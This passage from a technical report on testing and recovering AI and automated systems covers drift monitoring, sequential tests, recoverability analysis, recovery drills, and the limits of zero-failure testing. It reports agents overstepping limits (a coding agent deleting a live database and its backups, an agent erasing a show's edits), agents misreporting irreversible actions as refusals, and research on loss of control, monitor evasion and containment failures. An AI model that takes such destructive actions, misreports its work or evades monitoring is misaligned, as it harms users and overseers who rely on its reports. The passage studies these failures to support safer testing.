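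Intermittent loss is the easiest to overlook. If a loose cable doubles the miss rate from 10% to 20% on one day in seven, the weekly average rises only to about 11.4%. The fault is much easier to see if the operator has recorded the shift, scanner and temperature for each result and can sort by them.

Many monitoring tools track a system's inputs instead of its results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that the correct answers are often unavailable while the system is running, so engineers watch for drift instead. It distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. In weld inspection, a brighter scanner would cause data drift. A new standard that made smaller pores unacceptable would cause concept drift, because the same film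 would need a different answer.

Input drift and falling accuracy can occur separately. The models may read the brighter films well, in which case a drift alarm wastes time. After the change in standard, the films look the same as before, so a monitor that checks only the films can't detect the loss of accuracy. An input alarm is a good reason to measure accuracy but can't replace the measurement.

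Correct answers also arrive late, and from an unrepresentative set of cases. A missed defect may be discovered only when a pipe leaks years later. Because radiographers check only a sample of the films the AI passes, the plant learns about false alarms much sooner than about misses. The operator should file late answers under the date of the inspection. Otherwise a problem that began in March may appear to have begun in September.

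Seeded cases avoid the delay because testers know the answers in advance. A stored digital image can't be used to detect a change in the scanner, because it never passes through it, so the plant also needs physical test welds that staff X-ray again. Seeded cases should arrive at random times so that they can catch a fault that occurs only at night. The number of seeded defects affects how carefully radiographers look, since those who see a defect in every fifth film will look harder than those who see one in a thousand. Staff must also remove the seeded results before they enter the weld register, where they could prompt a repair order for a weld that doesn't exist.

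### How many seeded defects it takes

Suppose the operator accepted the weld system when it missed 10% of actionable defects and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 20%. Checking a fixed number of seeded defects would work, but it often uses more films than necessary because the answer may be clear early on. With Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the operator updates the evidence after every film and stops once it is strong enough to decide between the two rates.

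1. Choose the two miss rates to tell apart, here p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.20.
2. Choose the acceptable error rates. Here the test may have a 5% chance of reporting a rise that hasn't happened and a 5% chance of missing one that has.
3. Start a score at zero. For each missed defect, add ln(p₁/p₀) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. For each defect found, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118.
4. If the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, conclude that the miss rate has risen to 20%. If it reaches −2.94, conclude that the rate is still 10%. Otherwise, check another seeded defect.

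Each result's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability at a 20% miss rate to its probability at a 10% miss rate. A miss is twice as probable at the higher rate, so its score is large and positive, while finding a defect is only slightly less probable, so its score is small and negative.

If the true rate is 20%, the score rises on average by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044 per defect. The test ends at +2.94 about 95% of the time and at −2.94 about 5% of the time, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.94 ≈ 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.044 gives an average of about 60 seeded defects. If the rate is still 10%, the same calculation gives about 72. A test of fixed size with the same error rates would need about 130. The figures of 60 and 72 are averages, so some tests will run much longer, particularly if the true rate is between 10% and 20%.

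Without seeded cases, the operator would have to wait for natural defects. At a hypothetical rate of one defective weld in 1,000, collecting 60 defects would take about 60,000 welds. The operator would also have to inspect every weld by another method to know which defects the system had missed.

### An alarm that keeps running

The sequential test suits a single question, such as whether a new scanner has made things worse. It is less suitable for watching a system for years. If the operator simply let the score run, a long good period would drive it far below zero, and a later deterioration would have to climb all the way back before anyone noticed. The *cumulative-sum* method (CUSUM) solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

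Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where Sₜ is the score after the t-th seeded defect and xₜ is the amount that this defect adds. Dividing the earlier amounts by 0.118 and rounding gives a version simple enough for a wall chart. Add 6 points for a miss, subtract 1 for a find, never go below zero, and raise the alarm at 25.

Suppose the system misses the third seeded defect. The score rises to 6. The system then finds the next five, lowering the score to 1, and misses the ninth, raising it to 7. If misses stay this far apart, the score will stay low. But if the system then misses the 14th, 16th, 22nd, 24th and 26th, the score reaches 25 and the alarm goes off. The chart also shows roughly when the trouble started, because the score was last at zero just before the third defect. The operator can start by re-reading the films from that point.

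With these settings, a rise to 20% sets off the alarm after about 49 seeded defects on average, starting from a score of zero. If the rate stays at 10%, a false alarm occurs about once every 490 seeded defects. A plant that seeds 20 defects a week would therefore detect the change in about two and a half weeks and have about two false alarms a year.

Two false alarms a year are tolerable, but a plant with ten scanners, each with its own chart and 20 seeded defects a week, would have about 20 a year. Staff who investigate that many may not take the next one seriously. Raising the alarm level from 25 to 31 roughly halves the number of false alarms and adds only about 15 seeded defects to the average delay. This is usually worthwhile unless harm builds up quickly. At 1,000 welds a week, one of them defective, a delay of two and a half weeks means about 0.25 extra missed defects on average. The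 same delay could be far too long for an agent that can send messages or move money.

Both methods detect only declines in performance on the kinds of defect that were seeded. If every seeded defect is a pore, the chart won't show a growing failure to detect lack of fusion. Both methods also assume that results are independent, so each seeded defect should be a separate flaw.

### Locked systems and systems that keep learning

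A *locked* system, such as the weld models, stops learning before deployment. Its performance can still decline because the scanner, the welds and the staff change, but the system itself stays the same. A system that keeps learning during use is harder to test because it may have changed since its last test.

Freezing a copy for testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Rossi learns as it runs, and when Khilji and colleagues tested a frozen copy with no disturbance, its cost was 609 units, compared with 204 for the version that kept learning. When measurements arrived late, the learning version beat the crude rule by 965 units, but the frozen copy lost to it by 234. Testers who examined only the frozen copy would have wrongly concluded that the system people would run does worse than the crude rule when measurements are late.

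Further training can also make a system worse. When Hè and colleagues retrained their controllers on the difficult conditions they and others had found, performance on ordinary traffic often fell, and in the worst case Sage's shortfall there grew 15-fold. They instead left each controller unchanged and added simple rules that adjust its action in recognisably risky states. The first round of rules removed between 79% and 85% of the worst-case gap and slightly improved normal performance.

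A developer who wants a system to keep learning could release each change as a new version, after first testing it on a fixed set of old and new cases. This locks the system between releases, which gives up some of the benefit of continued learning. If learning has to be continuous, seeded cases become more important but also more fragile, because the system may learn from them and then score better on seeded defects without performing better on real ones. The developer should therefore keep the seeded cases out of the data the system learns from.

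### Agents on long tasks

An agent's performance can change within a single task, even if its model is locked. Its record of earlier steps grows, early mistakes affect later decisions, and files accumulate in its environment. Anything left there can carry over into later runs, as the messages between OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in, so a later run may not start from the state the testers intended.

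An agent can have a low completion rate on long tasks without getting worse as it goes along. If it has a constant 99% chance of doing each step correctly and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete only 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). To find out whether an agent deteriorates, testers can place subtasks of equal difficulty near the beginning, middle and end of a long task and compare the results. If the agent does worse on the later ones, testers can use a small factorial design to help find the cause, giving the same subtask to a fresh agent and a long-running one, each in both a clean environment and a cluttered one.

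Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, took a different approach, building a monitoring system that combines 20 signals from running agents into a "Trust Margin" score out of 100 and forecasts it eight hours ahead. In a controlled experiment, Liu injected faults and compared the predicted fall in the score with the actual fall. The results for four of the faults look extraordinarily good:

| Injected fault | Predicted change | Actual change |
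|---|---|---|
| Data collection from important plugins switched off | −8.5 | −8.7 |
| Memory exhausted | −12.3 | −12.1 |
| Flood of short sessions | −15.7 | −16.0 |
| Agent stuck in a loop of tool calls | −18.2 | −17.9 |

The "actual" column appears to report the same Trust Margin score rather than how well the agents did their work, so errors of 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 100 are less impressive than they look. Anyone who knew how the score was calculated and which signals a fault would disturb could predict the change by arithmetic, without learning whether the agents' answers had become worse. The first fault shows this most clearly, because it switches off data collection, and 16 of the 20 signals depend on data that the monitoring software collects. The score could fall because the monitor had lost its inputs, while the agents carried on as before. Liu also writes that the score isn't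 meant to assess the quality of a model's output.

The forecasts from real use are also less impressive than they look. Over 15 days, they were wrong by an average of 1.9 points, but the score itself varied little, with an average of 86.8 and a standard deviation of 2.9. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. During periods of real degradation, when a forecast would have been most useful, the average error was 7.8 points, about four times the overall figure. Liu calls this a 116% increase, which doesn't fit the numbers. There were few such periods to learn from, and the paper gives their number as two, four or nine in different places.

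The experiment is therefore better evidence that the score responds to its inputs than that it can warn of failure. The worry behind it is reasonable, since an agent can keep returning well-formed answers while their content gets worse. A fairer test would hide tasks with known answers in the agents' ordinary work and have someone grade the responses without seeing the score. Testers would then inject some faults that spoil the answers but not the technical signals, such as an outdated reference document, and others that disturb a signal but not the answers, such as a broken logger. A useful score would fall with the first kind of fault and stay the same with the second.

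### What "unpredictable" can mean

Developers and critics both call AI systems unpredictable, but they may mean different things by it, and a testbed helps with some kinds of unpredictability more than others.

A failure may be unpredictable because the designers didn't foresee it. For example, Park tended to send small jobs to slow servers. Once Hè and colleagues had found this failure, they could describe the risky situation in a one-line rule and prevent much of the damage. Testbeds work best for failures of this kind, but they can reveal only those that occur under conditions the testers or their search program can reach.

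A failure may also be impossible to forecast from earlier measurements, even if everyone knows it could happen. A testbed helps here if the failure has a precursor. For example, engineers can wear out several brakes on the glovebox arm and see whether stopping times lengthen before a brake fails. If they do, the operator can monitor stopping times. But if a supplier replaces the model overnight, measurements of the old model will have given no warning, so the operator has to detect the change quickly.

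Finally, a system may behave differently in identical runs because chance affects how it works. Repeated runs can measure this kind of unpredictability but can't reduce it. If the arm drops an object in 3 of 100 identical runs, another 1,000 runs will give a more precise estimate of the drop rate. Lowering that rate requires changing the arm or its controller. If neither can be changed, the operator needs a glovebox in which a dropped object does no harm.

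## Testing whether a system can be brought back to safety

An alarm is useful only if somebody can still act on it. A system can become unrecoverable while still performing well, so people need to test recoverability separately, by deliberately putting the system into a bad state and trying to get it out.

### An exact definition

A state of the system and its surroundings is recoverable if some use of the available interventions is sure to bring it to a condition people will accept, within a set time and without serious harm on the way. Behaviour is unrecoverable if it leads to a state that isn't recoverable.

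Adding an intervention, allowing more time or accepting a worse end condition can increase the number of recoverable states but never reduce it. A developer's claim that "operators can always recover the system" therefore means little until the developer specifies which interventions operators can use, how much time they have and what end condition counts as recovery.

The end condition is often the hardest to agree on. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical AI planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Recovery can require less than that, since a refund may satisfy a customer without erasing the original payment. It can also depend on timing, which this definition leaves out, because a refund next month doesn't help someone who needs the money tonight.

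*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between ways of recovering from harm. People valued different things in different contexts, and sometimes preferred a quick, targeted repair to a comprehensive one. The people who would have to live with the result should therefore help define G before the test.

### Time to harm in the glovebox

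The same fault in the glovebox arm can be recoverable for an automatic stop but not for a human operator. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a fault sends the arm towards the wall at 100 mm per second from 120 mm away, so it will hit in 1.2 seconds unless something stops it.

| | Automatic stop | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the fault | 0.05 s | 0.8 s |
| Time to decide | 0 s | 0.5 s |
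| Time to act, until the brake engages | 0.10 s | 0.3 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 15 mm | 160 mm |
| Distance covered while braking | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Gap needed | 25 mm | 170 mm |

The gap needed is

vt + v²/(2b),

where v is the arm's speed, t is the time from the fault until the brake engages, and b is the rate at which the brake slows the arm, here 500 mm/s². The automatic stop succeeds with 95 mm to spare. The operator has no chance from the moment the fault begins, even though the arm won't touch anything for another second.

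Suppose the brake wears until it slows the arm at only 100 mm/s². The arm then needs 65 mm to stop automatically, and it still stops before the wall. With a new brake but twice the speed, the arm needs 70 mm. With a worn brake and twice the speed, it needs 230 mm and hits the wall. An engineer who tested the two changes separately would have thought the arm had plenty of room to stop.

### Finding the states that can still reach safety

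Engineers can extend this calculation to a whole system with *reachability analysis*, which works backwards from the acceptable states:

1. Start with the set of acceptable states, G.
2. Add every harmless state from which some intervention leads into the set in one time step, whatever the faulty system does.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set. After k rounds, the set contains every state that is recoverable within k time steps.

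In symbols, if H is the set of harmful states, then R₀ = G and

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {x not in H : some a in A leads from x only to states in Rₖ}.

*Viability analysis* is a related method that identifies the viable set, the states from which operators can keep the system out of harm indefinitely. A robot arm holding up a heavy container may be harmless now, but it is outside the viable set if its motor will soon overheat and there is nowhere to put the container down.

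Neither analysis requires a model of the neural network that steers the arm. Step 2 allows for anything the controller might do, which fits the nuclear regulators' advice to assume that the AI fails. But the answer depends on knowing the current state. A frozen camera image, for example, might show the arm 200 mm from the wall when the real gap is 20 mm. For an agent with network access, the state includes every computer it can reach, so nobody can list all the possible states and testers have to rely mainly on drills.

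In *runtime assurance*, engineers pair a complex controller with a simple, well-understood one, and a monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the recoverable set. In the glovebox, the monitor might trigger the brake whenever the gap between the arm and the wall falls to the arm's stopping distance plus 15 mm for sensor error. The arm then couldn't work within 40 mm of the wall at 100 mm per second, but it could work to within about 18 mm at 20 mm per second, so it would have to move more slowly near the wall. The monitor and the brake also need to be tested with fault injection.

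Other researchers have tried to make the learned system itself avoid dead ends. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) cites work on "reset policies", which a system learns to avoid states that would be hard to return from, and on penalties for actions that change which states an agent can still reach. These methods could reduce the number of emergencies, but a learned reset policy can fail, so it doesn't replace an independent stop.

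### When recovery depends on chance

Some recoveries depend less on physics than on chance, such as whether anyone reads a particular alert today. A *Markov chain* can describe these cases as a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An *absorbing state* is one the system never leaves.

Suppose a degraded system recovers with probability r in each time step and enters an absorbing "lost" state with probability u. Otherwise it stays degraded. If L is the probability that it is eventually lost, then

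L = u + (1 − r − u)L, so L = u/(r + u).

If the recovery rate r is 0.09 per step and the loss rate u is 0.01, the risk of loss per episode, L, is 0.01/0.10, or 10%. This is ten times the risk per step because the system stays degraded for ten steps on average. Doubling the recovery rate has the same effect as halving the loss rate, reducing L to about 5%.

A system that has recovered can still degrade again. If each episode carries an independent 10% risk of loss, the chance of at least one loss passes 50% by the seventh episode (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

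The model also keeps the chance of recovery constant however long the problem lasts, which is often too optimistic. Suppose each step is a day and the operator deletes old backups after ten days, which reduces r from 0.09 to 0.01. The system has a 35% chance of still being degraded at that point, and from then on it is as likely to be lost as to recover. The total risk of loss rises from 10% to about 24%.

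Some software errors become impossible to correct immediately, without a gradual decline. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 step-by-step records of agents at work to find when a mistake could no longer be corrected. They could establish the exact moment in nine cases, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. Faster detection would not have helped, so those mistakes could only have been prevented. In 14 other cases, the mistake was still correctable at the end. The nine cases may not be typical, because the researchers counted a case only if they could prove that correction was possible just before an action and impossible just after it.

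### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At least four things can be impossible to restore: the physical or financial surroundings, the data and accounts that an agent has changed, the model, and the organisation's ability to work without the model. Restoring one doesn't restore the others, so a drill should check each separately.

The failure at the stockbroker Knight Capital is a well-documented case of financial damage. The company's software used no machine learning, but the attempt to recover went wrong in a way that could happen with any automated system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

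In July 2012, Knight installed new trading code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, which still had an old, defective program on it. When the market opened on 1 August, that program began sending orders without accounting for those already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when staff should disconnect it from the market. Staff tried to diagnose the fault while the software was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which returned those servers to a version nobody had checked was safe. This activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

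Stopping the orders didn't put Knight in a safe state either. It still held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

A group of investors saved Knight Capital from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading company, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight recovered if G is "the firm keeps trading" and A includes a rescue by outsiders, but not if G is "the firm keeps its money".

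Knight had an earlier chance to catch the error, before it lost any money. In the roughly 90 minutes before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. A drill that injected the same fault could have shown that staff wouldn't act on the emails.

### Data that an agent has changed

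*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how people can undo them. Applied to the weld inspection system, the classes might look like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a film | None needed |
| Exactly reversible | Changing a label in the weld register, with the old label on record | Write the old label back |
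| Can be compensated for | Ordering a repair | Cancel it and pay the contractor's fee |
| Neither | Deleting the only film of a weld that is now inaccessible | None |

A better model may take fewer bad actions, but making a deletion reversible requires changing the tools, for example by having "delete" move files to a folder that the agent can't empty.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. No human supervisor could reliably have stopped it in that time, and the backups were no help because the same command could delete them.

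The rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Even a perfect restoration of the database a few days later would have been too late for those people. Time also mattered when an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of a TV show, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes. Editors can redo such work, but perhaps not before the broadcast date.

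Backups can also fail to restore all the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one in July, and that backups saved only some of the data. A drill should therefore measure how much recent work is missing after a restoration, as well as how long it takes. With a backup every midnight, a deletion at a random time destroys 12 hours of work on average and 24 hours at worst.

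### The model and the organisation

A model that keeps learning can lose behaviour that its owner wants back. The obvious remedy is to save the old version, and a small experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) supports this. The researchers changed the written instructions of an agent handling airline tasks, then tried to undo the change. Restoring a saved copy brought back the earlier behaviour almost completely, with a fidelity of 0.95. Fidelity was about 0.16 lower when an optimisation program had to write the reversal without seeing the old instructions.

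This is limited evidence about trained models, because the researchers changed the model's instructions, not its weights. They also tried only three closely related ways to undo the change, and tested them on different tasks from those they used for the saved copy. But saving the weights before each round of training takes little work compared with finding out whether a trained model can be repaired without them. The owner also has to save the surrounding software and settings, and check that the old version still runs. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require it to keep the old version available. Restoring the old version can't recall answers the model has already given to users.

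An organisation may be unable to manage without the system even when everything else is intact. Suppose a plant produces 1,000 weld films a week and a radiographer can read 100. If the plant has kept only three of its ten radiographers, switching off the AI leaves 700 films unread each week. The weld system's failure table gives "return to human reading" as the recovery plan for several failures, and that plan wouldn't work at this plant.

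The plant can test this by switching off the AI for a week and measuring the backlog and how many seeded defects the radiographers find. Repeating the test every year would show whether their skill is declining.

### Running a recovery drill

A recovery drill tests the whole process from the fault to the acceptable end condition. The suggested procedure below compares runs with and without a fault, as *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) did for AI agents.

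1. Write down the interventions, the time limit, the acceptable end condition and who may order a stop.
2. Save the starting state, and run the task normally to check that the system can do it.
3. Restore the starting state, run the task again and inject a fault at a chosen moment.
4. Have the people or devices that would respond in real use trigger the stop or rollback.
5. Record when the fault began, when somebody noticed, when they decided to act, when the stop took effect and when the system reached the end condition.
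6. Compare the surroundings with the normal run, and list the residual damage, meaning anything missing, duplicated or wrongly changed.
7. Let the system resume work and check that the repair lasts.
8. Repeat from a worse state until recovery fails.

In step 8, testers look for the edge of the recoverable set. They could put a soft dummy wall in the glovebox and start the fault 120 mm from it, then 80, 50 and 30 mm. The automatic stop was calculated to need 25 mm, so if it fails at 50 mm, some part of the system is slower than its designers believed. A few successes at 120 mm would test only the easy case, and would be too few to show with much confidence that even that case works.

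For a database, a worse state might mean the fault has gone unnoticed for a week, the usual administrator is on holiday and the main password no longer works. Testers should run some drills without warning the staff. They can announce others in advance to measure how quickly the stop itself works.

Testers should determine the residual damage by inspecting the environment rather than relying on the agent's report. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task.

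### How well agents recover

Sah and colleagues focused on an old problem in computing, the lost confirmation. For example, an agent tells a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice.

In 2,880 pairs of runs, agents using two small models completed 84% of tasks when no fault occurred. When a confirmation went missing, they correctly completed only 47% of the tasks they could complete normally. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of tasks normally. With simple retrying, they recovered in 21% of the cases they had completed normally.

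The timing of the fault made a large difference. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered on four tasks where the researchers could place a fault before, during or after the change:

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again, with an identifier so the service can ignore repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
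| Check what happened, then try again if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

A drill that injects faults only before the change would make all three methods look equally good. The identifiers helped little because many services ignored them. When the researchers made every service in all 12 tasks recognise repeated requests, recovery from a lost confirmation rose to 97% with the same models. The tasks ran in simulated services with one fault at a time, so real recovery rates could be lower. Still, the result suggests operators can gain more from fixing their tools than from waiting for a better model.

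Dokme and colleagues saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error on its own, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from there. Before the test, they showed that 57 of the errors could be corrected by correcting them, and proved from the software that 15 could not. It remained unknown whether the other 57 could be corrected.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Those figures include errors that nobody could have corrected, but even among the 57 errors with a known fix, there were 12 that no model corrected under any condition, although the available tools were sufficient. Whether an error is recoverable therefore depends on who or what attempts the repair, so A should specify who or what will carry out the intervention.

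Across all 12 models, the correction rate stayed at about 2% when the researchers told them that they had inherited an error, or even where it was. Supplying a repair plan raised the rate to 11%. An alert such as "something went wrong at step 14" may therefore be of little use to an agent that has to make the repair. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception on customer service tasks, where each additional piece of information helped.

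Ordinary success scores missed much of the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the normal test still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. Even when the researchers corrected the error before handing over to the agent, the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) found similar weaknesses in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Even the strongest agents it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited ability to restore an earlier state. Agents trained heavily on completing tasks improved less when explicitly told to recover, perhaps because their training had rewarded only progress towards completing the task.

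### Rollback that makes things worse

An attempted recovery can do more damage than leaving the system alone, as it did at Knight. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined cases in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. In 30 of 143 cases with a clear outcome, this caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated a rate of about 25%.

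Searching the logs for repeated commands found only 41% of the harmful recoveries, because many involved a new mistake. In 30 cases, a rule for blocking duplicate changes would also have matched identical changes that the task required. Asking the model to label each operation didn't detectably help in a small pilot, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it tried again.

Restoring a saved state avoids some of these problems if enough of the state was saved. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting an agent's information doesn't restore the files or records it has changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent is less likely to repeat it.

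No saved state includes the outside world. Suppose an agent sends a payment at noon and the operator restores it to its state at 11:55. The agent has no record of the payment and may send it again. It may word the request slightly differently, so the bank treats it as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that prevent this by keeping a separate log of every action that has already reached the outside world. The log must survive the rollback, and someone must identify in advance which actions belong in it.

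Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, reports that it was the rarest capability examined, and that undoing effects outside the agent was rarer still. A regulator who hears that an agent "supports rollback" should ask whether this covers its memory, its unfinished work or the payments it has already made.

### Loss of control as the extreme case

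The most serious kind of unrecoverable behaviour that people discuss is loss of control over advanced AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI systems that neither people nor automatic safeguards can effectively restrain, with little or no prospect of regaining control. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, among earlier works on the same risk. In this case, nothing in A works, even though A includes everything that developers and governments could do.

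Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The containment failures of 2026 fell short of it, because staff could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening. But the agents had acted outside their limits for days before anyone intervened, so the time available for recovery depended largely on how much damage they happened to do.

Huang and colleagues tried to measure the conditions that might lead to loss of control. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, using 29 sets of tasks. The overall score is the product of the three:

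score = motive × capability × evasion.

A model that scores zero on any one of them therefore scores zero overall. The researchers then ran each model through 400 simulated cases in contained environments, covering unauthorised changes to AI systems, harmful competition between agents, hidden aims and cooperation to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the harmful aim and a monitoring model didn't flag it.

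Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. However, there were only 13 models, five of them from the same family, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, for individual models in individual scenarios. Some correlation is unsurprising because the researchers built each scenario around traits that the score measures.

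The study is useful for deciding which models need closer examination. Additional training aimed at one model's weaknesses, combined with a monitor informed of them, cut the model's failure rate from 32% to 22%. But some of the published cases directly instruct the model to do something harmful, so a failure may reflect obedience more than an aim of the model's own. The monitor also read each record only after the run had finished. The test therefore measured whether misbehaviour escaped notice, not whether anyone could have stopped it or repaired the damage.

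Huang and colleagues accept a deeper objection, that nobody can safely rehearse a real loss of control. Testers still have control as long as they can end the experiment and restore the environment, and once they can't, it is no longer a test. A capable system might also behave well until it was outside the testbed. The models in the study averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, although they scored much lower for actively sabotaging controls.

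Testers can still rehearse parts of the response. They can hide copies of a harmless program across a sealed network and see whether staff find them all, or time how long staff take to cancel every password an agent holds. They can also check whether essential services keep running when staff shut down the computers that host the agent. If staff miss a copy in a sealed network of 100 machines, they would probably miss one on the internet. Finding every copy would be weaker evidence that they could find every copy of a real system, which could have more places to hide and might be trying to avoid detection.

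## How much a test without failures proves

A system that passes every test may still fail in use, because the tests may have been too few to expose a rare failure. A clean record puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, but that limit is usually higher than people expect, and it depends on assumptions that often do not hold for AI systems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a chance below 5% as too small to believe, so the highest value of p that a clean record leaves open satisfies

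(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The last column of the table is based on the glovebox arm attempting one grasp a minute, day and night.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for the arm |
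|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The first row applies to recovery drills. A team that runs 59 drills and recovers the system every time has shown only that recovery succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the true rate is 95% and the system needs recovery 20 times over its lifetime, there is a 64% chance that at least one recovery fails (1 − 0.95²⁰). Few organisations would run 59 full drills, and ten drills without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

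At a 95% confidence level, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. The probability that a particular system that passed is within the limit also depends on what people knew about it before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A good system can also fail the test. If the arm drops one object in 100,000, which is ten times better than a target of one in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of dropping at least one in 30,000 grasps. Testers could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 grasps to reach the same conclusion.

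### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so someone testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years.

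Developers usually remove bugs as they test, so they might hope to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% over six successive versions. Extending the trend, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

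The argument is weaker for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system acts once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected wait of 1.3 years instead of a million. Weld inspection is a little like this, because a computer can read films much faster than a plant produces them. But somebody must know the right answer for each film, so testers would run out of separate, well-understood flaws long before they ran out of computing time.

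Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with earlier beliefs, doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is

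(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

which is about one half. Three clean weeks with the glovebox arm would give this assessor only even odds of three more. To be confident about a much longer period, the assessor must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

### What other evidence adds

Those reasons could come from the design, from mathematical analysis or from experience with similar systems. They are hard to quantify without exaggerating their strength. In *conservative Bayesian* methods, the assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports, then makes the least favourable assumptions about whatever that leaves unspecified.

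For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, after studying the arm's emergency stop, that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. The least favourable assumption is that the stop, if it is good, is only just that good, and that if it is bad, it is only slightly worse than 1 in 10,000, where a test is least likely to expose it. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence is

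0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

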